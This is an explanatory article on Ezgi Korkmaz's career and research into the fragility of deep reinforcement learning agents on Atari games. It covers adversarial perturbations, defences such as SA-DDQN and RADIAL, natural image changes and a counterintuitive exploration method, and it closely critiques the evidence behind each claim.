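# Ezgi Korkmaz: career and research on the fragility of deep reinforcement learning

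## Career, publications and the problem Korkmaz studies

Ezgi Korkmaz is a machine-learning researcher who works on deep reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a neural network learns to make decisions by trial and error. Most of Korkmaz's papers examine agents that play Atari games well but fail when the screen image changes slightly, sometimes by less than a person could notice. Other researchers have devised training methods meant to prevent these failures, and much of Korkmaz's work since 2021 tests whether those methods work and what drawbacks they have.

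### Career

*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) lists Korkmaz's affiliation as the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm but gives no job title. *The Hidden Linear Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a seminar abstract on the Norwegian School of Economics website, lists University College London (UCL) instead. The abstract's date, 30 April 2024, appears only in the file name. Korkmaz's conference paper of the same year also lists UCL.

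The rest comes from Korkmaz's personal website as it stood in February 2026. There, Korkmaz reports a PhD in artificial intelligence and machine learning from UCL, an MSc thesis written at the University of California, Berkeley, and time "recently" at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Korkmaz doesn't say whether the thesis was for a Berkeley degree, or whether the time at DeepMind was an internship, a visit or a research post. Korkmaz also gives no dates, dissertation title or supervisor, and mentions no later post.

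Korkmaz does not list a postdoctoral position or a professorship either. The website links to a guest article on the blog of Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, that discusses one of the papers, but this is not evidence of an affiliation.

### Publications

The publications are much better documented than the posts. In machine learning the main results appear at peer-reviewed conferences more than in journals, and Korkmaz lists eight papers at five of them:

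- Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in 2021
- the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2022, 2023 and 2026
- the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2023 and 2024
- the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) in 2025
- the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026

Korkmaz has also written a dozen workshop papers, the earliest from 2020. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to the conferences, and Korkmaz presented several of the papers at more than one. A few are on unrelated subjects, including one that summarises machine-learning work on Covid-19 and another that looks for bias in large language models. Korkmaz also gave a tutorial on AI safety at AAAI in 2025.

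Korkmaz did nearly all of this work alone. *Ezgi Korkmaz*, a page in the computer-science bibliography dblp, lists Korkmaz as the sole author of every entry up to September 2024 except the 2023 ICML paper, whose second author is Jonah Brown-Cohen. No other co-author on a main-conference paper is known. Single authorship is unusual in this field, where papers often have five or ten authors. When two of Korkmaz's papers agree, the same researcher has usually chosen the games, the attacks and the measure of damage in both, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement with another group's results would be.

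### Policies, Q-values and Atari games

Reinforcement learning starts from a formal model of a task, the Markov decision process or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. In the Atari game Pong the state is, roughly, what the screen shows; the actions are movements of a paddle; the reward is a point won or lost. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. The agent's goal is a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible,

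$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Many of the agents in Korkmaz's experiments get to a policy by way of Q-values. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the network's estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. An agent with good estimates has an easy choice: it takes the action with the highest one. Getting good estimates is the hard part, and it works by repeated correction. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives a reward $r$, arrives in a new state $s'$, and compares its old estimate with what it now has reason to expect:

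$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a).$$

Researchers call this quantity the temporal difference. Suppose the agent expected 2 points from a move, got 1 immediately, and now expects 3 more from the new state. Ignoring the discount, the temporal difference is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, and the agent raises its old estimate by a fraction of that.

For a small task, the estimates fit in a table. A game screen has too many possible images for that. Since the work of Mnih and colleagues in 2015, researchers have instead used a deep neural network to compute the Q-values, which is why the field is called deep reinforcement learning. Korkmaz studies a problem that arises from this approach, which is that a network that computes values from pixels can compute very different values when the pixels change slightly. Researchers usually test these networks on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a collection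 of Atari games, each of which counts as one MDP. Nearly all of Korkmaz's experiments use it.

### Recent work on learning and fairness

Three of the recent papers are less about fragility, and the best documented of them is about the speed of learning. An agent that always took the action it rated highest might never discover that its ratings, called Q-values, were wrong, so it has to try other actions during training. In the standard method, $\epsilon$-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$. *Counteractive RL* (Korkmaz, 2026), a spotlight paper at NeurIPS 2025, proposes that the agent instead take the action with the *lowest* Q-value on those occasions.

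Korkmaz explains why choosing the lowest-rated action makes sense, though it seems counterintuitive. Early in training, the network's ratings are close to random, so this action earns about as much reward as one chosen at random. But the temporal difference subtracts the old estimate, so an unusually low estimate produces an unusually large difference. The agent therefore gets a larger correction from a single step in the game.

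Korkmaz proves a version of this under two assumptions. The first is that the reward from the lowest-rated action differs from that of a random action, on average, by less than some amount $\eta$. The second is that the value of the best available action changes, on average, by less than $\delta$ from one state to the next. Let $D(s)$ be the gap between the average Q-value in a state and the lowest one. The expected temporal difference from the lowest-rated action then exceeds that from a random action by more than

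$$D(s) - 2\delta - \eta.$$

If four actions have Q-values of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2, the average is 0.05 and the gap is 0.25. With $\delta$ and $\eta$ both at 0.05, the guaranteed advantage is 0.10. If the gap is narrow enough or the errors are large enough, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The first assumption fits best at the beginning of training, because once the network has learned something, its lowest-rated action probably is a bad one. The theorem concerns the size of the corrections, so experiments are needed to test whether larger corrections lead to faster learning.

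Korkmaz ran the main experiments on the Atari 100K benchmark, which allows an agent only 100,000 interactions with each of 26 games. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. With a standard learning algorithm, the median score across the games was 0.093 for the new method, 0.038 for $\epsilon$-greedy, and 0.046 for a rival method that adds random noise to the network. Korkmaz describes the gain over $\epsilon$-greedy as an improvement "by 248%", but that figure corresponds to the ratio of the two medians, about two and a half. The increase is nearer 146%. The advantage was smaller among the games where the agents did best, with scores of 0.376 and 0.294 at the 80th percentile. All of these agents remained far below human play on the typical game, as expected after so little practice. The change takes two lines of code and no extra computation, and scores also roughly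 doubled with a second learning algorithm.

The usual proof that Q-learning converges on the right values requires every action to have some chance of being selected in every state. Korkmaz acknowledges that an agent that only ever takes its highest-rated or lowest-rated action may break this condition. Korkmaz writes that adding a little random noise can restore it, and that the ordinary noise of training was enough in these experiments.

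The title of the 2026 AAAI paper *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Design and Evaluation Paradigms* suggests that it studies how researchers build and compare learning algorithms. Korkmaz cites it in *Counteractive RL* among the works whose agents explore with $\epsilon$-greedy.

Korkmaz announced two papers for ICLR 2026. *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* returns to the drawbacks of defensive training, and the conference's page lists no other author. In slides dated 1 February 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Security and Safety*, Korkmaz (2026) lists the second paper as "Fair Reinforcement Learning" under Korkmaz's name alone, but the list of single-author papers on Korkmaz's website omits it. The conference's site has a page for *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI*, which is very probably the same paper, though this match is based on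 the title.

The paper is about fairness when people's values conflict, rather than about Atari games. Developers commonly fit AI systems to human values through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which treats people's preferences as noisy readings of one shared ranking and so does not account for groups whose values conflict. An existing criterion, quantile fairness, covers several agents with competing values. But the earlier algorithm for achieving it needed explicit access to every state, action and transition probability, and had to solve optimisation problems that grew with the number of states and actions. The new algorithm uses ordinary policy training as a component and does not depend directly on those numbers. In tests, it gave fairness guarantees competitive with the earlier work, using orders of magnitude less computation and data.

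### Adversarial perturbations

The larger part of Korkmaz's work takes up where learning ends, with a finished policy and an altered image. The idea came from image classification. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that a change too small to see could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Their method was slow. In 2015 Goodfellow and colleagues found a much quicker one, which takes a single step in the direction that most increases the network's error:

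$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x J(x,y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x,y) \rVert_p}.$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label and $J$ the error that the network learned to reduce. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows how much the error would rise if each pixel changed slightly. Dividing it by its length $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ keeps only the direction, and $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the exploration probability above) sets the size of the step. Later methods take several smaller steps and adjust the direction after each.

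Two groups, Huang and colleagues and Kos and Song, independently applied adversarial perturbations to reinforcement learning in 2017. These are small changes to an observation, computed to make the policy choose a worse action. They can do more harm to an agent than to a classifier, because a wrong move in a game changes the situation the agent faces next, while mislabeling one picture doesn't affect the next picture.

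In the 2021 paper, Korkmaz uses a more exacting attack, which Carlini and Wagner devised for image classifiers in 2017. It searches for the smallest change that alters the decision, rather than taking a step of fixed size. For an agent with Q-values, this means finding the observation closest to the true one in which a different action gets the highest Q-value. Korkmaz chose this attack because it had already broken several proposed defences. The changes can be tiny. One limit in the 2021 experiments is 1/255 per pixel, a single step on the 255-step scale that computers commonly use for brightness.

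The main defence is adversarial training, which penalises a policy during learning for changing its decision under small worst-case perturbations. Training without such a defence is called standard training, or "vanilla" training in the papers. Early versions of adversarial training for reinforcement learning mixed perturbed images into the training data. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues treated the problem as a game between the agent and an opponent that tries to lower its reward. The two methods Korkmaz tests most are SA-DDQN, from 2020, and RADIAL, from 2021. For SA-DDQN, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the MDP to include an adversary that tampers with what the agent observes. They presented the resulting agents as more robust to both deliberate attacks and natural measurement errors.

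Adversarial training guards against the worst change within a small distance of the true image, and nothing guarantees that an agent trained this way will also cope with other kinds of change. Image classification gave reason to doubt that it would, because networks with adversarial training tend to be less accurate on ordinary pictures. In 2021 Korkmaz asked, more specifically, whether the training removes an agent's non-robust features or replaces them with new ones. Non-robust features are patterns in the input that help the network decide but that a tiny change can flip.

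To compare the damage across games with very different scoring, Korkmaz uses a measure called impact, the share of an agent's possible score loss that a change causes:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{\text{normal score} - \text{score under the change}}{\text{normal score} - \text{lowest possible score}}.$$

Impact ranges from 0, when the change does no harm, to 1, when the agent falls to the lowest possible score. In Pong, the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and it ranges from −21 to 21. An agent that normally scores 21 but scores 0 under attack has lost 21 of the 42 points it could lose, so the impact is 0.5.

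Because the scale depends on how well the agent normally plays, equal losses can produce unequal impacts. A mediocre Pong agent that normally scores 0 and falls to −21 has an impact of 1, though it loses as many points as the champion that fell from 21 to 0. This matters when comparing two training methods, since one may produce weaker players even on unaltered images.

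## Sensitive directions shared across states, games and training methods

Korkmaz began this line of work by studying attacks. *Nesterov Momentum Adversarial Perturbations in the Deep Reinforcement Learning Domain*, a paper for an ICML workshop in July 2020, addressed how to compute adversarial perturbations. In two later conference papers, Korkmaz examined why such perturbations exist and whether adversarial training gets rid of them. Korkmaz concluded in 2021 that the training removes some weaknesses and creates others. In 2022 Korkmaz argued that many weaknesses come from the games themselves, so that agents with different training, and even agents for different games, share them. The evidence that agents share weaknesses within a game is fairly good, but the evidence for sharing between games is much patchier.

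### How adversarial training changes the sensitivity

In the 2021 paper, Korkmaz compared the patterns of adversarial perturbations for agents with standard training and agents trained with SA-DDQN. For both kinds of agent, Korkmaz used Carlini and Wagner's attack to find a minimal perturbation that changed the action while altering every pixel by less than 1/255.

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the picture. A slow fade across the screen has a low frequency, and a checkerboard of single pixels has the highest possible. Korkmaz measured how much of each perturbation's energy lay at each frequency and averaged the results. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations that changed an SA-DDQN agent's action were smoother, with more of their energy at low frequencies, than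 the fine-grained ones that worked against standard agents.

Korkmaz infers that adversarially trained agents may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes. A more modest explanation is that the training reduces sensitivity to high-frequency changes and leaves sensitivity to low-frequency ones about the same. The smallest perturbation that still worked would then be a low-frequency one, even if the agent were no more sensitive to such changes than before. Work on image classifiers gives this explanation some support. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) found that adversarially trained classifiers were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones.

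The shift has parallels in image classification. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) reports that perturbations are concentrated at low frequencies for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports the same tendency in adversarially trained networks for ImageNet, a much larger set, but finds that the sensitive frequencies vary with the dataset, architecture and training method. Results from three Atari games and one defence are therefore limited evidence for a general rule.

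Korkmaz's other test, KMAP, looks for the pixels an agent depends on. It sets one pixel at a time to zero and checks whether the agent would now choose a different action. If so, it records how much worse that action is by the network's own estimate:

$$K(i,j) = Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a_{ij}).$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the network ranks highest in state $s$, and $a_{ij}$ is the one it ranks highest when the pixel at position $(i,j)$ is blank. Both Q-values come from the unaltered image, so a pixel scores zero unless blanking it changes the top-ranked action.

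Korkmaz measures how widely the sensitivity is spread by dividing the sum of the entries in this map by the square root of the sum of their squares. If $k$ pixels matter equally and the others not at all, the result is $\sqrt{k}$. For a screen of 84 × 84 pixels, the result ranges from 1 to 84, and a lower value means the sensitivity is concentrated in fewer pixels.

| Game | Standard training | SA-DDQN |
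|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 4.9 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 11.3 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 1.95 |

The Pong figures correspond to about 2,480 equally important pixels under standard training and about four under SA-DDQN. This does not make the SA-DDQN agent more fragile overall, because the ratio stays the same if every drop in Q-value doubles or halves. Blanking a bright pixel is also a far larger change than the 1/255 that SA-DDQN trains against. (A companion measure, HMAP, compares the network's whole distribution over actions before and after the blanking. It came out at almost exactly 84 for every agent, so its sparsity figures distinguish very little.)

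The locations of the sensitive pixels are better evidence for new weaknesses. In RoadRunner they formed several rows for the standard agent and a column elsewhere on the screen for the SA-DDQN agent. In Freeway the standard agent's sensitive pixels lay along the part of the screen where it plays, while the SA-DDQN agent's formed a regular grid. Korkmaz hypothesises that adversarial training separates an agent's vulnerabilities from the features that matter for playing well. BankHeist and RoadRunner fit this hypothesis less well. In BankHeist both agents had a similar sensitive patch, which Korkmaz links to the fuel gauge, and in RoadRunner even the standard agent's sensitive rows were in an area the player can't enter.

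### What SA-DDQN's certificate guaranteed

Korkmaz also reports that Carlini and Wagner's attack overcame SA-DDQN's "certified defence" within the certified limit of 1/255. Taken literally, that is impossible, because the certificate is a mathematical proof. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) certifies one action in one state at a time. It calculates an upper bound on how far each other action's Q-value could rise above the preferred action's, across all images within 1/255 per pixel of the true one. If no other action's Q-value can exceed the preferred action's, no attack within that range can change the action.

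But many actions had no certificate. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of the method. One uses calculated limits of this kind during training, and 100% of its actions had a certificate in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and only 47.5% in RoadRunner. The other searches for damaging perturbations by trial, which can miss the worst one, and none of its actions had a certificate in any of the four games. Korkmaz doesn't specify which version the 2021 experiments used, so the attack may have succeeded in uncertified states or against agents with no certificates at all. The Freeway result suggests the latter, or some difference in how Korkmaz trained the agent, because all of the first version's actions in that game had certificates in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

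Even a high certification rate gives little information about the final score. If an attacker can choose between two actions in each of 20 uncertified states, there are more than a million possible courses of play to check. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that checking them all is impractical, and claim a guarantee on the score only where every action in a test run is certified, as in Pong.

Later tests by other researchers suggest that the defence mostly works within its limit and weakens beyond it. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports results for the released SA-DDQN agents under two attacks other than Carlini and Wagner's. Under the more damaging attack, the certified version's RoadRunner score fell from 46,372 to 44,960 at 1/255 per pixel, to 20,910 at 3/255, and to 3,074 at 5/255. In Pong, the agent kept its perfect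 score at 3/255 but lost almost every point at 5/255.

### High-sensitivity directions

The 2021 experiments computed a perturbation for a particular image. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, asked what happens when the same perturbation is added to other images. This requires a definition that is not tied to one state. An obvious candidate is a direction in which a small step changes the agent's action, but a different action isn't necessarily a worse one, and a game has no answer key. Korkmaz therefore defines the idea by the total reward. Let $G(x)$ be the total reward that a policy can expect from an episode when $x$ is added to every image. A vector $v$ is a high-sensitivity direction for that policy if, for some $\epsilon > 0$,

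$$G(\epsilon v) \ll G(0),$$

while for a random vector $r$ of the same length as $v$,

$$G(\epsilon r) \approx G(0).$$

In words, adding the same small step to every image ruins the agent's score, and adding random noise of equal length does not.

A simple linear policy shows how such directions can arise. Suppose the screen has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, and the agent scores each action by multiplying every pixel's brightness by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose also that the weights for two actions, $a$ and $b$, form perpendicular vectors $w_a$ and $w_b$ of length 1, and that the agent prefers $a$ because it scores 0.5 higher than $b$. Adding $0.51\,w_b$ to the image raises the score of $b$ by 0.51 and leaves the score of $a$ unchanged, so the agent switches to $b$.

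If the weights are of equal size across the screen, the step changes each pixel by 0.51/84, or about 0.006 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That is roughly one and a half steps of 1/255. A random step of the same total length typically changes the gap between the two actions by only

$$0.51 \times \frac{\sqrt{2}}{84} \approx 0.009,$$

because in 7,056 dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular one. Noise would have to be almost 60 times as effective as usual to flip the choice.

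The step also doesn't depend on the particular image. It makes the agent choose $b$ in every state where $b$ trails by less than 0.51, so if $b$ is a bad move in many of those states, the agent keeps making it. Korkmaz proves a general version for linear policies whose weight vectors have similar lengths and are not too closely aligned, and calls the same behaviour plausible for deep networks, without a proof. The argument covers only one policy, though, and doesn't imply that an agent for another game has similar weights.

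### Testing directions in other states and games

To find out how far a direction carries, Korkmaz computed it in one randomly chosen state and added it to every image of a different episode:

$$s_i^* = s_i' + \kappa\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert_2}.$$

In the simplest version, both episodes came from the same game and the same policy. In other versions, the direction came from a different game, a differently trained policy, or both. Korkmaz set the length $\kappa$ so that Gaussian noise of that length did little harm, and averaged each result over 10 episodes. The experiments used six games and computed the direction with either Carlini and Wagner's method or an elastic-net method that also favours changing fewer pixels.

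The table gives the impact of each change, from 0 (no harm) to 1 (collapse).

| Game under attack | Same game, Carlini-Wagner | Same game, elastic-net | Other game, Carlini-Wagner | Other game, elastic-net | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.118 | 0.764 | 0.022 | 0.496 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.649 | 0.961 | 0.919 | 0.816 | 0.027 |
| JamesBond | 0.019 | 0.612 | 0.304 | 0.910 | 0.038 |
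| CrazyClimber | 0.956 | 0.980 | 0.036 | 0.993 | 0.054 |
| TimePilot | 0.228 | 0.517 | 0.017 | 0.312 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.946 | 0.045 |

Within a game, the elastic-net directions did serious damage everywhere. Independent work supports the idea that sensitive directions are shared across states. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) built perturbations that don't depend on the image. These wiped out the performance of agents in three Atari games while changing each pixel by at most 0.01.

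How much harm a direction from one game does in another depends heavily on the method used to find it. In BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, Carlini-Wagner directions from another game did no more harm than noise. Elastic-net directions did far more harm in all three, with an impact of 0.993 in CrazyClimber compared with 0.036 for Carlini-Wagner. Korkmaz notes that the elastic-net method finds high-sensitivity directions more consistently but doesn't explain why.

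One possible reason is that a perturbation confined to fewer pixels must change each of them more to reach the same length $\kappa$. Gaussian noise spreads over the whole screen, so it is a poor control for such a concentrated change. A better control would make equally strong changes to the same number of randomly chosen pixels. Without that control, some of the apparent transfer between games might be a general weakness to strong changes in a few pixels.

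A single direction sometimes did more harm than a fresh perturbation for every image. In JamesBond, the elastic-net impact was 0.612 for the single direction and 0.098 for the fresh perturbations. Korkmaz found that the fixed direction kept pushing the agent towards one action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. She found that the fresh perturbations caused a mixture of wrong moves instead. The same thing happened in CrazyClimber, where 70.8% of changed decisions went to a single action and the agent got stuck. In TimePilot, only 18.5% went to a single action.

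Korkmaz takes these consistent shifts as evidence that the directions correspond to non-robust features. The idea of non-robust features comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that image datasets contain these fragile patterns and that classifiers learn them because they are useful. The linear example would lead one to expect a push towards one action, but the same push would appear if a network fell back on a default action whenever its input looked unfamiliar. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

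### Adversarially trained agents

Korkmaz then applied directions from agents with standard training to SA-DDQN agents. A direction from CrazyClimber caused 54.6% of the possible score loss in RoadRunner and 65.9% in Pong, but only 24.1% in BankHeist. Directions from a standard agent for the same game caused 39.7% in RoadRunner, 75.8% in BankHeist and 100% in Pong. Gaussian noise caused at most 6.1%.

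SA-DDQN clearly did not remove every weakness that standard agents have, but the numbers are too uneven to support Korkmaz's conclusion that the two kinds of agent share "the exact same" high-sensitivity directions. It is also unclear whether SA-DDQN failed at its own task, which is only to protect against changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. Korkmaz limits the total length of the perturbation but gives neither the value of $\kappa$ nor the largest change to any one pixel. The certified Pong agent keeps its perfect score within the 1/255 range, so a total collapse in Pong means either that the perturbations were larger or that Korkmaz tested an agent without the certificates.

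### Games or networks?

Korkmaz attributes the shared directions to the training environments. If the games contain the non-robust features, even a better training algorithm may still learn them, and researchers who compare algorithms on the ALE may be misled by a quirk of that benchmark.

But the agents have much in common besides the games. Researchers commonly shrink every screen to an 84 × 84 greyscale image and feed it to a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position. Networks of this type might develop similar weaknesses whatever game they are trained on. That would make it less surprising that a direction from CrazyClimber, a game about scaling a building, harms an agent that plays Pong. It would also fit the JamesBond result, where elastic-net directions from another game did more damage (0.910) than directions from JamesBond itself (0.612).

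Korkmaz tested whether the network design matters by transferring directions to four variants of the agent. The impact was 1.0 for all four with directions from the same game, and at least 0.966 with directions from another game. However, the test used only Pong, where nearly every direction worked anyway, and the variants are similar. They differ in how they sample past experience during training and in how the last layers combine their estimates. A more informative test would vary the image resolution or use a network without convolutions, in games where directions transfer less reliably.

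Evidence from simulated robots also suggests that a policy's weaknesses depend on the policy as well as the task. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compares policies that different algorithms produced for the same one-legged robot. Of the adversarial states found against one policy, 98% also worked against another, while 13% transferred in the opposite direction. The two figures should be much closer if the weaknesses came entirely from the environment.

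Korkmaz has kept the original interpretation. In *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023), Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen cite the earlier results as showing that adversarially trained agents learn similar non-robust features. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Korkmaz describes the shared directions as "intrinsic to the training environment" and as a sign that deep policies are approximately linear. Neither paper retests the 2022 finding, and no other group is known to have repeated the transfer between games.

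## Natural image changes and the costs of adversarial training

All of the attacks described so far begin with a calculation on a trained network, even when the attacker then uses the result against a different one. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested natural changes that require no knowledge of the policy, such as brightening the screen or rotating it by a degree or two. These changes harmed the performance of standard agents about as severely as computed perturbations did. Korkmaz also concluded that adversarial training makes agents less robust to natural changes. The evidence for this second claim is much weaker, because it comes from tests that varied the strength of a few changes, and the paper's main side-by-side comparison, if anything, suggests the opposite.

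### The argument for a new definition

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers usually call an agent robust if its decisions survive any change that alters each pixel by no more than some small amount.
2. Some natural changes do as much damage as computed perturbations, look smaller to a person, and require no access to the policy.
3. Training an agent to resist small pixel changes can make it more vulnerable to natural ones.
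4. So small pixel changes are the wrong yardstick, and researchers need another definition of robustness.

The opening premise describes SA-DDQN and RADIAL fairly, since both define the threat by a limit on pixel changes. Testing SA-DDQN on natural changes is also fair, because Zhang and colleagues claimed that it protects against natural measurement errors too.

Korkmaz tests six changes. One adjusts brightness and contrast by turning each pixel value $s$ into $\alpha s + \beta$. Others rotate the image by 1.4 to 5 degrees, shift it by a pixel or two, or tilt its perspective so that no corner moves more than 3 pixels. Another blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and the last adds JPEG-style compression artefacts.

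To measure how large a change looks, Korkmaz uses LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network trained to recognise pictures. Both images go through the network, and LPIPS compares the activity they produce in several of its layers:

$$d(s,\hat s)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot\big(y^{l}_{hw}(s)-y^{l}_{hw}(\hat s)\big)\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $y^l_{hw}$ is the normalised activity of layer $l$ at position $(h,w)$, the weights $w_l$ set how much each channel counts, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. Identical images have a distance of 0. Earlier work found that distances of this kind match people's judgements of similarity much better than pixel differences do.

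The table compares Carlini and Wagner's attack with the perspective change on standard agents, averaged over 10 runs.

| Game | Attack: impact | Attack: LPIPS | Perspective: impact | Perspective: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.982 | 0.066 | 0.998 | 0.040 |
| JamesBond | 0.451 | 0.262 | 0.865 | 0.012 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.996 | 0.014 |
| Riverraid | 0.928 | 0.271 | 0.968 | 0.042 |
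| TimePilot | 0.567 | 0.134 | 0.624 | 0.044 |

The perspective change did at least as much damage as the attack in every game, at a smaller perceptual distance. Of the 30 combinations of change and game, 27 had a smaller LPIPS distance than the attack. The exceptions were compression in TimePilot and blurring in TimePilot and in BankHeist, where the blur's distance was 0.167 and the attack's was 0.066. One of the mildest changes was in JamesBond, where $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 20$ turn a black pixel slightly grey and leave a pixel of value 200 unchanged, but the agent still lost 91% of the score it could lose.

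So the second premise is well supported for standard agents, with some reservations. Carlini and Wagner's method minimises the change in pixel values, not LPIPS, and an attack designed to minimise LPIPS would presumably score lower on that measure. Researchers developed LPIPS using photographs, so it may exaggerate the visibility of faint noise on Pong's flat background.

Korkmaz's word "imperceptible" is too strong for some of the settings. In Riverraid, $\alpha = 2.4$ and $\beta = -275$ would turn every pixel darker than about 115 black, assuming the usual scale of 0 to 255. The settings also differ from game to game, so somebody had to choose them. If Korkmaz chose them by watching the score fall, the changes used some information about the agent, though far less than an attack that needs the whole network.

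### How the two defences work

SA-DDQN adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss, which is based on the temporal difference. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest Q-value on the true image $s$, and let $B(s)$ be the set of all images within the permitted distance of it. The penalty is

$$R(\theta)=\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q_\theta(\hat s,a)-Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*)\big],\;-c\Big\}.$$

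The bracket measures how far another action $a$ is ahead of $a^*$ on an altered image $\hat s$. The two inner maxima select the action and the altered image for which this lead is largest. If the result is negative, no permitted alteration can change the decision.

The constant $c$ limits how large a lead the penalty encourages. Suppose $c$ is 1 and $a^*$ leads by 0.3 on the worst image. The penalty is −0.3, and training can lower it by widening the lead. Once the lead reaches 1, widening it further leaves the penalty at −1. The penalty does not depend on whether the Q-values are correct.

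RADIAL calculates the highest and lowest Q-value that each action could have across all permitted images, by passing a range of values for every pixel through the network layer by layer. It then penalises overlap between the preferred action's Q-value range and another action's. The penalty gives more weight to an overlap when the other action has a much lower Q-value on the true image, since switching to it would be a worse mistake.

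### Do adversarially trained agents cope worse?

Korkmaz applied the natural changes to agents trained with both defences, using the same settings as for standard agents. These are the impacts:

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: standard | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
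| Compression | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blurring | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shifting | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of these numbers can't be used to rank the methods, because the agents' performance had already fallen as far as it could. Of the table's 24 comparisons between a defended agent and a standard one, only four show a gap of more than 0.05, and the defended agent did better in all four. The largest gap came from blurring in BankHeist, which barely affected the SA-DDQN agent but ruined the standard agent's performance.

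A second experiment, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes, supports the third premise. Adding anything from 3.1 to 20 to the brightness of every pixel made adversarially trained agents fail almost completely but had a negligible effect on standard ones. This is a better test because the change is weak enough for standard agents to still perform well.

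Even the smallest of those shifts is about three times the 1/255 per pixel that SA-DDQN trains against, so the collapse doesn't contradict SA-DDQN's certificate. The sharp collapse at 3.1 may also depend on the game or on the particular agents Korkmaz trained. If the 10 runs were 10 episodes played by one trained agent, as in some of the earlier papers, the error bars don't include differences between agents trained the same way.

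Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial training concentrates on the fine-grained, high-frequency changes that computed attacks make, and leaves agents more exposed to changes at other frequencies. Brightness and perspective changes mainly affect low frequencies. Her explanation fits the SA-DDQN agent's success with blurring in BankHeist, since an agent that depends less on fine detail should lose little when a blur removes it. It doesn't explain why RADIAL, which trains against the same kind of change as SA-DDQN, collapsed under the same blur.

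Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran what seems to be the only independent test of these natural changes in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. In two games, they compared a standard agent with one trained by Zhang and colleagues' method. The table gives the final scores, where higher is better.

| Change | Pong: standard | Pong: defended | Freeway: standard | Freeway: defended |
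|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blurring | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

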